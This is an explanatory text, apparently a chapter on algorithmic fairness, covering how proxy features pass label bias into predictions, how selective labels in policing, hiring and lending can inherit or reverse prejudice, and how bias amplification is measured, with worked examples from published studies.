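The health program that predicted costs did not use race as an input, and the toxicity models received only text, yet both put Black people at a disadvantage. This can happen because other features, which researchers call proxy features, can carry information about a person's group. Deleting the group column therefore keeps bias in the labels out of the predictions only to the extent that the remaining features don't reveal the group.

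### A model that does not see the group

Suppose the hiring firm deletes the group column and trains a new model. For applicants who are 60% likely to be qualified, a model that used the group column gave scores of 0.60 in group a and 0.48 in group b. The new model has to give everyone with the same file the same score, which is the average of 0.60 and 0.48, weighted by each group's share of the people with that file. If half belong to each group, the score is 0.54 and everyone passes a threshold of 0.5. If 90% belong to group b, the score is 0.49 and everyone fails, including the few members of group a.

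Isley and colleagues prove a general result about this. Write the recorded label as the true label plus an error, Y′ = Y + B. Let L be the average error in group a minus the average error in group b, which is the size of the label bias. Let p(x) be the probability that a person with features x belongs to group a. (In this section, p and q have different meanings from before.) The result assumes that, within each group, the error is unrelated to the features. A model that learns the average recorded label for every combination of features then predicts

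prediction = prediction from true labels + average error in group b + L × p(x).

The middle term is the same for everyone, so it disappears when one compares two versions of the same file, as the correspondence measure does. What remains is their Proposition 2:

model's bias = bias of a model trained on true labels + L × R,

where R is the average of p(T(X, a)) − p(T(X, b)), or how much the inferred probability of group a rises when someone rewrites a file to signal group a instead of group b. If rewriting a file never changes this probability, R is 0 and the model inherits none of the label bias by this measure. If rewriting always moves the probability from 0 to 1, R is 1 and the model inherits all of it.

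The assumption about errors holds for an evaluator who gives an extra point to every member of group a. It doesn't quite hold for the hiring firm, whose evaluators mark down only qualified people, because the features help to predict who is qualified. It is badly wrong for evaluators who distrust one college.

### From pairs of files to group averages

Unlike the correspondence measure, which compares two versions of one file, the gap in average predictions compares two groups of real people, who differ in more than their names. Label bias adds L × p(x) to each prediction, so it widens this gap by L times the difference between the average p in group a and in group b.

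Let q be the share of group a in the whole population. A person with features x belongs to group a with probability p, so averaging over group a means weighting each person by p, and averaging over group b means weighting by 1 − p:

average p in group a = E[p²] / q,

average p in group b = (q − E[p²]) / (1 − q).

Here E[p²] is the average of p² over everyone. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

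(E[p²] − q²) / (q(1 − q)) = Var(p) / (q(1 − q)).

The share of the label bias that reaches the gap in average predictions is the variance of p divided by q(1 − q), where p is the probability that a person belongs to the group given their features, and q is the proportion of all people who belong to it. The share is 0 if the features carry no information about group membership, because p then equals q for everyone and has no variance. It is 1 if the features identify the group with certainty, because p is then always 0 or 1 and its variance is q(1 − q).

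For example, suppose the only input to the firm's model is which sport an applicant plays, and sport is unrelated to being qualified. The recorded rates are still 50% for group a and 40% for group b.

| | Rowers | Footballers |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80 | 20 |
| Group b | 20 | 80 |
| Recorded as qualified | 48 | 42 |
| Score | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The average score is 0.468 in group a and 0.432 in group b, a gap of 0.036. The formula gives the same answer. The probability p is 0.8 for rowers and 0.2 for footballers, so its variance is 0.09. Dividing by 0.25 gives a share of 36%, and 36% of the label bias of 0.10 is 0.036. With weaker proxies, where p is 0.6 or 0.4, the share would be only 4%. But a threshold can turn a small gap in average scores into a large gap in acceptance rates. If the firm accepts everyone who scores at least 0.45, it accepts all the rowers and none of the footballers,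 and the gap in acceptance rates is 0.60.

The same ratio matters when auditors don't know people's groups and must estimate them, for example from surnames and addresses. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) considers two ways to estimate a gap between groups from these probabilities. One counts each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. The other fits a straight line that relates outcomes to the probabilities and uses its slope. The paper's definitions imply that the first estimate equals the second multiplied by Var(p)/(q(1 − q)), where p is a person's probability of belonging to one of the groups and q is the average of p. The first estimate can therefore be much smaller than the second when the proxies are poor.

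Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to the group, actual members must have higher outcomes on average than non-members. Within each group, outcomes must also tend to rise with that probability. An auditor can check both conditions on a small sample of people whose group is known. On voter data, this approach gave limits on the gap up to 5.5 times tighter than earlier methods.

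### The admissions study

Isley and colleagues tested their proposition on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy for the 2025–2026 cycle. They again treated the admissions officers' scores as the true labels. Most of these scores were between 10 and 17 on the 4-to-20 scale. They then made biased copies of the scores by adding a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracting a random amount averaging b points from each woman's, so L was 2b. They repeated this for values of b from 0 to 2.5.

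The researchers did not give the model the applicants' gender. The main inputs were text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The researchers used 250 numbers for each of four types of document: résumés, transcripts, essays and letters of recommendation. They fitted a weighted sum of about 1,000 features to the biased scores, with a penalty on large weights, and made predictions for applicants outside the training data.

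The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. Given a random man and a random woman, a model using them ranked the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time. This figure is known as the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. Rewriting an application to signal the other gender changed the inferred probability of being male by 0.91 (±0.01) on average, so R was 0.91. The model trained on the officers' actual scores had the bias of −0.64 mentioned earlier, which favours women. For b = 1, the proposition therefore predicts

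−0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18,

or a male advantage of about 1.2 points for the same application. The measured bias broadly followed the predictions as b increased. At b = 0.35, the two terms cancel, so a correspondence test would find roughly no bias in a model whose training labels favoured men by 0.7 points.

To see how this would affect admissions, the researchers selected the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. As b rose, the share of women among those selected fell steeply, and at b = 2.5 it was effectively zero. The average of the officers' original scores for the selected applicants also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

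A second embedding model revealed gender nearly as well by AUC (98.2%), but its R was only 0.67, and the bias rose more slowly with b, as the proposition predicts. Transmission depends on how far the probabilities move, which AUC does not measure because it depends only on how a model ranks people. The proposition fitted less well for random forests, which average many decision trees, because their predictions are not a simple linear function of the training labels.

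### Four ways to remove group information

Isley and colleagues compared four remedies. The first was to delete gender cues before computing the embeddings, for example by changing "he" and "she" to "they" and removing names. Both versions of a rewritten application then become identical, so the correspondence measure must be zero. But models could still predict gender from the remaining text with an AUC of 81.3% (±2.6%), presumably because of many small differences in what men and women had done and how people wrote about them.

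A model trained on such texts can pass a correspondence test and still transmit label bias to the group averages. The formula for group averages roughly estimates how much bias is transmitted if the groups are the same size and the log-odds of being male are normally distributed with equal variance in each.

| Features | AUC for gender | Approximate share transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 99.6% | 0.9 |
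| Text without gender cues | 81.3% | 0.3 |
| Expert-defined criteria | 61.7% | 0.04 |

With b = 1, a share of 0.3 would add about 0.6 points to the gap between men's and women's average predictions, even though rewriting names or pronouns would not change anyone's score.

The second remedy was to adjust the embeddings so that no feature was correlated with gender. If the features contained no information about gender, neither label bias nor real differences in qualifications could affect the group averages. Any admissions rule based on such features would accept men and women at equal rates, even if one group had stronger applicants. In the experiment, the class admitted this way had lower actual scores than the class chosen by the expert criteria, and the predictions still had a moderate bias on the correspondence measure. Isley and colleagues add that US courts might consider this remedy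 illegal gender balancing.

The third remedy kept the model unchanged but ran it on a male and a female version of every application and averaged the two predictions. This also makes the correspondence measure zero, since both versions of an application get the same average. Yet it admitted substantially fewer women than the expert criteria did, and the admitted class was much less academically prepared. The original model's bias of −0.64 had favoured women, and averaging removed that advantage. Isley and colleagues argue that the advantage was a reasonable correction for information missing from the embeddings. The officers didn't seem to favour women. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41.

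The fourth remedy was to choose features for their relevance instead of trying to remove gender from everything else. The researchers worked with the admissions staff to define 396 criteria: 335 from transcripts (such as grades in particular courses), 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model then scored every application on each criterion, producing what Isley and colleagues call a rubric embedding. Models based on it had almost no bias on the correspondence measure at any value of b, and the classes they admitted were the most gender-balanced and had the highest actual scores. A random tenth of the features was enough to keep the bias near zero, but models with more features chose better classes.

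The comparison probably favours the rubric somewhat, because the researchers treated the officers' scores as the truth, started from the officers' scoring guide, and revised the criteria when a preliminary model disagreed sharply with the officers. If the officers were prejudiced about what counts as a good application, the criteria could contain the same prejudice. A second test partly addresses this concern. The researchers used the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who enrolled in 2024, and again added bias in favour of men. Models based on the criteria selected students with higher actual grades than models based on the embeddings did.

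The rubric cannot fix a distorted weight on a legitimate criterion. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men have worked in public service, the groups are the same size, and evaluators add a point to every man's score and subtract one from every woman's. Three quarters of the people with public service are women, so the average error in their labels is −0.5, compared with +0.33 for everyone else. A model trained on these labels with public service as its only criterion will therefore undervalue it by 0.83 points. This hurts men and women with public service equally, but three times as many women as men have it. The correspondence measure would be zero, because changing a person's name doesn't change whether they have worked in public service.

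Isley and colleagues simulated a similar problem by giving an undeserved reward to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still had almost no bias on the correspondence measure and admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the reward grew, the quality of the rubric models' admitted class fell, eventually below that of the embedding models' class. Field of study was among the criteria, so the rubric models could learn the reward directly.

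### Why extra features can make predictions worse

Julian Nyarko and other researchers proved that giving a model more features can make its predictions worse when the labels are biased. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), Nyarko describes the common view that researchers should give a model as much data as possible because it can't hurt. On this view, they would use even shoe size or the price of coffee if it helped to predict reoffending. This reasoning works when the labels are correct and there is enough data.

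The formula from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues for how a new feature Z changes the squared error on the true label, V − 2C, shows why. Let d be the change in one person's prediction when the model gains the feature. For any label, the change in squared error is

average of d² − 2 × average of [d × (label − old prediction)].

The first average is V, which measures how much the feature moves the predictions. For the true label, the second average is C, which measures how far the feature moves the predictions toward that label. For the recorded label, the second average is also V, because the new model predicts the average recorded label among people with the same features, including Z. The squared error on the recorded label therefore changes by V − 2V = −V, so it can never rise. A firm that judges its model against its own records will see an improvement even if the new feature makes predictions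 of the true label worse.

A simple case is a feature that only reveals group membership. Suppose the model's existing features don't reveal gender, and men and women with the same features are equally numerous and equally qualified. With b = 1 in the admissions study, the evaluators' errors then average out to zero in every applicant's prediction. If a new feature reveals gender perfectly, the model adds a point to each man's prediction and subtracts one from each woman's. V is 1 and C is 0, so the squared error falls by 1 on the recorded scores and rises by 1 on the true scores.

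The admissions data showed the same pattern. Models that used embeddings, with or without the criteria, predicted the biased scores better than models that used only the criteria, but predicted the actual scores worse. Isley and colleagues explain that officers score applications almost entirely on the criteria. Once a model has those, the rest of the text adds little information about an applicant's actual score but still reveals gender.

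In their 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyse the earlier example of a neighbourhood's level of policing, using a simplified model of arrests in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and behaviour each have an effect of 0.4 on arrests, and the other influences on past and future behaviour have a covariance of 0.4. One predictive model uses only past arrests to predict future arrests, and another also uses the neighbourhood's level of policing. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how much adding the level of policing changes the squared error.

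| Effect of neighbourhood on behaviour | Change in error on arrests | Change in error on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | +0.16 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.06 |

In the first row, the larger model has a squared error of 1.14 on behaviour, which is what it is meant to predict. Predicting the average for everyone would give a lower error, 1.00, even though the larger model is better at predicting arrests than the smaller one. Adding the neighbourhood makes predictions of behaviour worse until the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as the effect of policing on arrests. The simpler test, which looks for opposite correlations with the true and recorded labels, would detect the problem only when that effect is below about 0.09. If the labelling errors were random, C would equal V, and a new feature would improve both predictions by the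 same amount.

### The same symptom from correct labels

A model can also penalise signs of group membership even when every label is correct. Suppose a company rates its past applicants accurately on a five-star scale, and a certain kind of experience is worth one star. Among these applicants, 60% of the men and 40% of the women have it, and the two groups are otherwise alike. If the model's features don't capture this experience but do reveal gender, the model will score women 0.2 stars lower than men, because women's ratings are 0.2 stars lower on average. A woman who has the experience gets the same penalty as one who doesn't. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In this simple case, it equals the missing feature's effect on the rating times the difference in how common the feature is in the two groups.

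Proposition 3 of Isley and colleagues expresses this for any model that predicts a weighted sum of features:

correspondence measure = sum over features of (average change when the file signals group a instead of group b) × (weight).

A feature contributes only if rewriting the file changes it and it has a nonzero weight in the model. That weight can come from biased labels or from a missing feature that is more common in one group, but the formula doesn't show its source.

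*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models penalised the word "women's", marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

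Biased hiring decisions could explain this, but some details that Dastin reports would also fit models that lacked important information. The models learned to give little weight to skills that were common among applicants, such as writing various kinds of code, and they often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. If men in the applicant pool more often had some relevant experience that the models' list of about 50,000 terms didn't cover, "women's" could have received a negative weight even from fair hiring decisions. Both problems may well have been present.

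Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but the models might still have discriminated in other ways. Amazon later disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Removing signs of gender can help when the labels are biased, but when a relevant feature is missing, it may discard a useful substitute for that feature, as averaging did in the admissions study. Adding the missing feature is then the better remedy. The apparent bias against men disappeared when Isley and colleagues gave the model more features, which is good evidence that the model had lacked something relevant. A penalty that remained after adding features would be harder to interpret, since it could come from biased labels or from another missing feature.

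## Biased selection of the cases that get labels

Selective labels cover only some of the people in the training data. These labels may all be correct, whereas in most of the examples so far, everyone had a label but some labels were wrong. Police search records, for example, show whether someone had contraband, such as drugs or a weapon, only if officers chose to search that person, and officers may have chosen unfairly.

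*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of selective labels in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. Rambachan and Roth use police searches to work out when a model trained on selectively labeled data inherits the prejudice of the people who chose which cases got labels, and when it reverses that prejudice.

### Officers who know more than the data

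In their setup, the police database holds some features of each person (X), such as age, sex, and the time and place of the stop, as well as the person's group (A). Officers also notice things that the database lacks (U), such as how the person behaves. From all of this they estimate the probability that the person has contraband:

r = P(Y = 1 | X, U, A).

An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c with every search. A prejudiced officer gets an extra payoff, τ, from searching a member of group b. This officer therefore searches people in group a if r ≥ c, and people in group b if r ≥ c − τ.

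Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The extra payoff can represent dislike of group b, a lower cost of searching its members, or a misperception. In each case, officers search group b on weaker evidence. A data scientist then trains a model to predict contraband from X and A, using data on the people officers searched.

### Why more prejudice can lower a group's scores

Rambachan and Roth's first theorem concerns people with the same recorded features. As τ rises, the model's score for those in group b falls or stays the same, and the score for those in group a doesn't change.

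With enough data, the score for these members of group b is the share of searches that found contraband, which equals the average r of the people searched. If τ rises, the cutoff c − τ falls and officers search more people. The additional people all have a lower r than those already being searched, so including them cannot raise the average. The cutoff for group a is c regardless of τ, so that group's average does not change.

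Suppose everyone has the same recorded features, but officers can tell from behaviour that half of group b have contraband with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.2. If c is 0.5, unprejudiced officers search only the first half, and the model learns a score of 0.6. Officers with a τ of 0.4 have a cutoff of 0.1 for group b and search everyone in it. The model then learns

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

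If group a consists of the same two halves, its score is 0.6 in both cases. If a police force with prejudiced officers switched to searching everyone whose score is at least 0.5, it would go from searching half of group a and all of group b to searching all of group a and none of group b. Rambachan and Roth use the term "bias reversal" for the general pattern in which more prejudice against a group makes the model more favourable to it.

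The theorem compares more and less prejudiced officers, and it doesn't guarantee that group b ends up with a lower score than group a. If everyone in group a had an r of 0.3 and c were 0.25, group a's score would be 0.3, and group b's would still be 0.4 after officers searched all of its members. A small amount of prejudice may also change nothing. With a c of 0.5 and a τ of 0.2, the cutoff for group b would be 0.3, and officers would search the same people as before because nobody's r lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

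### The target decides the direction

The data scientist could train a model on everyone the police stopped, including those they didn't search. The two obvious targets are the officer's decision to search and the combined outcome "searched and found", which treats everyone who wasn't searched as having no contraband. The table gives the score for group b in the same example.

| Target | Training data | Unprejudiced officers | Prejudiced officers |
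|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | people searched | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Search | everyone stopped | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Searched and found | everyone stopped | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With either of the last two targets, the model inherits the officers' bias. Rambachan and Roth prove that this holds in general. A higher τ adds searches of group b and removes none, so it cannot lower the share of the group that officers search or the share of the group on whom they find something.

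Both targets are common. Developers of hiring software often train models to predict whom a company hired, and developers of some medical models count a missing diagnosis as a negative one.

In the last row, group b gets the correct score of 0.4, but group a gets only 0.3, even though its members are equally likely to have contraband. Officers never search half of group a, so a quarter of its carriers are labeled as negatives. This is the label bias of the earlier sections, with a false negative rate of 0.25 in group a and 0 in group b. Prejudice affects the first target only by changing who is in the training data, but it affects the other two by changing the labels.

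### A simulation with stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth tested these predictions on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme for 2008 to 2013. The data cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches, and the researchers used only the records of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people. They treated age, sex, build, time and place as the recorded features. They used the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", to represent the information that only the officer has.

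They kept only the stops that led to a search, so that they knew the outcome for everyone, and split them at random into two parts. On the first part, they trained a logistic regression to predict contraband from all the information, including the stated reason. They used its predictions to decide which searches in the second part a hypothetical officer would have made, with one risk threshold for white people and another for African Americans. They then hid the outcomes of the searches this officer would not have made.

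In the second part, the hypothetical officers always searched half of the people. The researchers varied the two thresholds so that African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of those searched, and measured bias as the white threshold minus the African American one. At each level of bias, they trained three new models, one for each target, without the stated reason. They then checked what share of African Americans fell in the top half of predicted risk.

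As bias increased, this share fell for the model that predicted contraband among people searched. It rose for the model that predicted searches and for the model that predicted "searched and found". All three results match the theory.

The fixed number of searches in the simulation probably strengthened the reversal. More searches of African Americans meant fewer searches of white people, at a higher threshold, which would tend to raise white people's scores. In the theorem, those scores stay constant. The simulation also provides little evidence about real officers, since its hypothetical officers followed the theory's decision rule exactly. It does show that the effect can survive with limited data and a simple model.

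### Hiring and lending

Prejudiced police officers create extra labels for group b, whereas prejudiced managers and loan officers create fewer because they turn more of its members away. Rambachan and Roth's result still holds, with the sign of τ reversed. A prejudiced manager hires people from group b only if their chance of success is at least c + τ, so those hired are better on average than one would expect from their files.

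Suppose all applicants have the same file, but a manager learns from interviews that half of each group would succeed in the job with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. If the manager's cutoff is 0.4, everyone is hired, and a model trained on the hires' performance predicts 0.7 for every applicant. If the manager instead requires at least 0.8 from group b, only the stronger half of that group is hired, and the model predicts 0.9 for group b and still 0.7 for group a. A firm that then used the model to hire everyone with a score of at least 0.8 would hire all of group b and none of group a.

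The same mechanism harms a group that the manager favours. If the manager sets a lower hiring standard for that group, the people hired from it will do worse on average, and the model will give later applicants from the group lower scores.

### Favourable, accurate and fair

More prejudice makes the scores for group b more favourable in both examples, but it makes them more accurate only in the police example, where the score falls from 0.6 to the correct average of 0.4. In the hiring example, the score rises from the correct 0.7 to 0.9, so the firm would expect 10% of its new employees from group b to fail, when 30% would.

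Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compares the profits a firm would earn from two models that screen disadvantaged applicants. One model predicts qualification and learns from the people a prejudiced manager hired. The other predicts the manager's decision and learns from all applicants. Jin proves that the two models are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. The model that predicts qualification earns more than the other below that level and less above it.

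Two extreme cases help explain this. If the manager hired every disadvantaged applicant, the first model has complete data, while the second learns only that they all get hired. If the manager hired only a few exceptional disadvantaged applicants, the first model overrates the rest. The second rejects nearly all of them, which is unjust but avoids the cost of hiring unqualified people. So a firm that cares only about profit may prefer the model that reproduces the manager's prejudice.

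Rambachan and Roth argue that if a search rule trained on prejudiced officers' data is unfair to African Americans, a rule trained on unprejudiced officers' data would be even more unfair, since it would search more African Americans and treat white people the same as the first rule does. They don't claim that their reversed model is fair. Their argument is sound as a comparison between two models, but collecting the better data also harmed group b. In the police example, the prejudiced officers searched an extra 50 of every 100 people in group b, and 40 of those 50 had nothing on them.

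### When the reversal fails

Several of the theorem's assumptions can fail. One is that the outcome is measured without bias, which is false if officers fabricate evidence against one group or ignore evidence against another. In the police example, officers who search everyone in group b find contraband on 40%. If they also planted it on a third of the rest, the recorded rate would rise to 60% and the reversal would disappear.

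Officers must also use information that the database lacks. If they relied only on recorded features, everyone in group b with the same features would have the same r, and officers would search all of them or none. The score for people they did search would then be correct for any τ.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tests the premise that screeners make good use of information missing from the data. It studies a large company that recruits consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. The company assigned applications at random to screeners, some of whom were much stricter than others. If the premise held, the applicants whom strict screeners invited to interview should have been more likely to be hired than those invited by lenient screeners. They weren't, which suggests that the premise fails there. Screeners saw little beyond the résumé and didn't meet the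 applicants.

The researchers also trained a standard model on the applicants the company had interviewed, to predict who would be hired. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people human screeners selected, but only 4.2% of those the model selected. This shows that selective labels don't always protect a group. The result is consistent with the theorem, which compares models trained on the choices of more prejudiced people with models trained on the choices of less prejudiced people, not a model with the people it learned from.

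Another model gave applicants extra credit when its estimate for them was uncertain, as it tends to be for people unlike past interviewees. The Black and Hispanic share of the applicants selected rose to 24.3%. The researchers estimated that the company would hire 27% of the people this model selected, 32% of those the standard model selected, and 10% of those human screeners selected.

The theorem also depends on the kind of discrimination. It allows for random errors in officers' judgment if the errors are unrelated to the unrecorded information and follow a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgments that are noisier for one group, could lead to different conclusions. Suppose the manager in the hiring example has room for half of each group and cannot interpret interviews with group b. The manager hires the stronger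 half of group a and a random half of group b. The groups are equally able, but the model learns 0.9 for group a and 0.7 for group b, so it carries forward the disadvantage created by the manager's poor judgment.

Some people even choose the weakest candidates from a group they are prejudiced against. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women with below-average interviews. In the hiring example, this manager would take women from the half with a success rate of 0.5, and a model trained on those hires would underrate all women. A firm could also deliberately hire the least productive minority applicants to give the group a bad track record.

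There is some evidence that police search minorities on weaker grounds, as the theory assumes, but this is hard to establish from the share of searches that find contraband. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either 5% or 50%. If officers search everyone above 10%, regardless of race, 75% of searches of white drivers succeed and 50% of searches of Black drivers do. The difference comes from the distribution of risk in each group, although it looks like prejudice.

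Researchers therefore developed a "threshold test", which estimates the risk distributions and the search thresholds together. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applied it and consistently found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. The lower thresholds may have explanations other than discrimination. For example, officers can legally search on less evidence when their safety is at risk, and they might set a lower threshold when they suspect a more serious drug.

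Finally, the model must know each person's group or be able to infer it. Suppose the model isn't given race, and most of group a lives in the north of a city while most of group b lives in the south. If prejudice leads officers to search more members of group b in the north, a smaller share of searches there will find contraband. The model will then lower its score for everyone in the north, and most of the people who benefit will be in group a. Proxy features pass label bias on to the predictions, but a reversal that favours group b may also depend on them.

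### Unfairness that remains after an adjustment

Selection can also undermine attempts to make a model fair. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied models whose error rates are equalised on selected data and which are then applied to everyone. They call the disparity that remains "residual unfairness".

Suppose a bank has applicants from two groups, a and b, and 100 in each group would repay a loan. Of those 100, 50 have high credit scores and 50 have medium scores, and the scores are accurate. In the past, the bank lent to all 100 in group a. In group b, it lent to the 50 with high scores but to only 10 with medium scores. It now plans to lend only to people with high scores. The table gives the true positive rate, which is the share who get a loan among applicants who would repay.

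| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| High scores only, past borrowers | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| High scores only, all applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After adjustment, past borrowers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After adjustment, all applicants | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The plan satisfies equal opportunity, but the bank can check only its past borrowers, and among them the plan seems to favour group b. To equalise the rates among past borrowers, the bank could reject 40% of group b's high scorers at random. Of the group b members who would repay, it would then approve 30 of the 60 past borrowers but only 30 of all 100 applicants. If the bank instead lent to two thirds of group a's medium scorers, the rates among past borrowers would both be 0.83, but the rates among all applicants would be 0.83 for group a and 0.50 for group b. Either adjustment would disadvantage group b, whereas the original plan did not.

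Kallus and Zhou's first proposition describes this in general. For each group, let Δ be the true positive rate among all applicants minus the rate among past borrowers. If the rates among past borrowers are equal, then

TPR(a) − TPR(b) among all applicants = Δ(a) − Δ(b).

After the bank rejects some high scorers, this is 0 − (0.30 − 0.50) = 0.20. Group b loses whenever past selection made creditworthy borrowers look better than creditworthy applicants as a whole by a larger margin in group b than in group a. Kallus and Zhou call this "disparate benefit of the doubt", because the bank had taken more chances on group a. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, equalising the true positive rates at any level between 0.58 and 0.95 harmed the disadvantaged group.

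A harsh lender helps group b under bias reversal but hurts it in the bank example because the two results concern different steps. In Rambachan and Roth's setup, the lender's extra information makes group b's scores too high. In the bank example, the lender uses only recorded information, so the scores are right, and the harm comes from measuring error rates on the wrong people. Both effects could occur at the same bank, and which is larger would depend on how much its loan officers knew that wasn't in the files.

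Kallus and Zhou also used the stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict which people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were innocent, and adjusted it to treat innocent people of every race equally in the records. They then estimated how it would treat innocent people in the city at large. The table gives the share of innocent people whom the model would wrongly target.

| | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
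|---|---|---|
| Past stops, every group | 11% | 14% |
| City, white | 11% | 15% |
| City, Black | 14% | 17% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% |
| City, white Hispanic | 20% | 22% |
| City, other | 16% | 17% |

The estimates for the city come from reweighting. In the bank example, the 10 medium scorers in group b who got a loan represent 50 who would have repaid one, so each should count five times. With these weights, the true positive rate of the original plan is 50/100 in both groups, as it should be. For the stop-and-frisk data, Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to stops in precincts and racial groups that were rarer in the records than in the census.

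They had to assume that people of the same race in the same precinct were otherwise alike, whether or not the police had stopped them. This is doubtful because the features included about 30 reasons for suspicion, and most people who walk past a police officer give no such reason. The percentages for the city are therefore rough. The method also assumes that the recorded features account for any link between selection and outcomes. It would fail if officers had useful information that the records lacked.

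Reweighting can't help if nobody like the missing people was ever selected. If the bank had lent to none of group b's medium scorers, there would be nobody to count five times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection often fail for selective labels, even when the decision-maker had only the recorded information.

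Another approach is to predict the missing labels and measure disparities on the completed data. Lenders call this reject inference. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) found that extrapolating from approved loans to rejected applicants could achieve smaller disparities than reweighting. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also fills in labels with a predictor. Such estimates depend on accurate predictions for people whose outcomes were not observed.

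### Evidence from bail decisions

Courts offer a better way to learn about the missing cases. New York City assigns bail judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, and some judges release many more people than others. Only released defendants can commit pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would show the rate for the whole population. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimated this rate by extrapolating from the most lenient judges, some of whom released at least 85% of defendants.

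The reliability of this result depends on the extrapolation, since no judge releases everyone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which analyses what can be learned from differences between decision-makers, considers the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. Arnold and colleagues obtained similar results with several methods of extrapolation.

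They first trained a conventional model on released defendants, without race as an input. On average, it gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had also found discrimination against Black defendants in both a simple and a more sophisticated model that did not use race.

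Correcting for selection reduced the model's squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial disparity. Most of the disparity came from the input features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and such convictions raised the model's risk predictions.

This suggests that selection may matter much more for accuracy than for disparities. When Arnold and colleagues removed the racial differences from the input features, the remaining disparity was small and statistically insignificant, even in a model trained only on released defendants. They did not test bias reversal directly, because they didn't compare models trained on the decisions of more and less prejudiced judges.

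## Predictions with a larger gap than the labels

Bias amplification is the gap in a model's predictions minus the gap in the recorded labels, when this difference is positive. By the identity linking the two gaps, the difference equals the error bias, [FP(a) − FN(a)] − [FP(b) − FN(b)]. The hiring firm's first model had a gap of 0.18 and the evaluators' labels had a gap of 0.10, so the model's amplification is 0.08. A model that copied the evaluators exactly would have zero amplification but would keep all their unfairness. If a model recovered the true labels, the difference would be −0.10.

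### Measuring amplification

Zhao and others introduced a measure of amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They studied a model that predicts which objects a photograph contains and whether the person in it is a man or a woman. For each object, they calculated

P(Â = g | Ŷ = 1) − P(A = g | Y′ = 1)

and averaged the results. Here Y′ records whether the object is present, Ŷ and Â are the model's predictions of the object and the person's gender, and g is the gender that appears in more than half of the training photographs with that object.

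*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure can pick the wrong group when one group is larger. Suppose 30 of 90 people in one group have the positive label, and 20 of 30 in another. The larger group supplies most of the positives, so the 2017 measure links the label with that group, although its members are half as likely to have it. A model that rejects the whole larger group and accepts the whole smaller one raises the gap from 0.33 to 1, but its score is −0.6. The measure also linked ovens with men, who appeared in 56% of the photographs with an oven only because the data had about 2.5 times as many men as women.

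The 2017 measure can also give different values for the same increase in the gap. Suppose 40 of 50 people in group a and 10 of 50 in group b have the positive label, a gap of 0.60. A model can raise the gap to 0.80 by rejecting everyone in group b or by accepting everyone in group a, with no other errors. The measure is 0.2 in the first case and 0.033 in the second.

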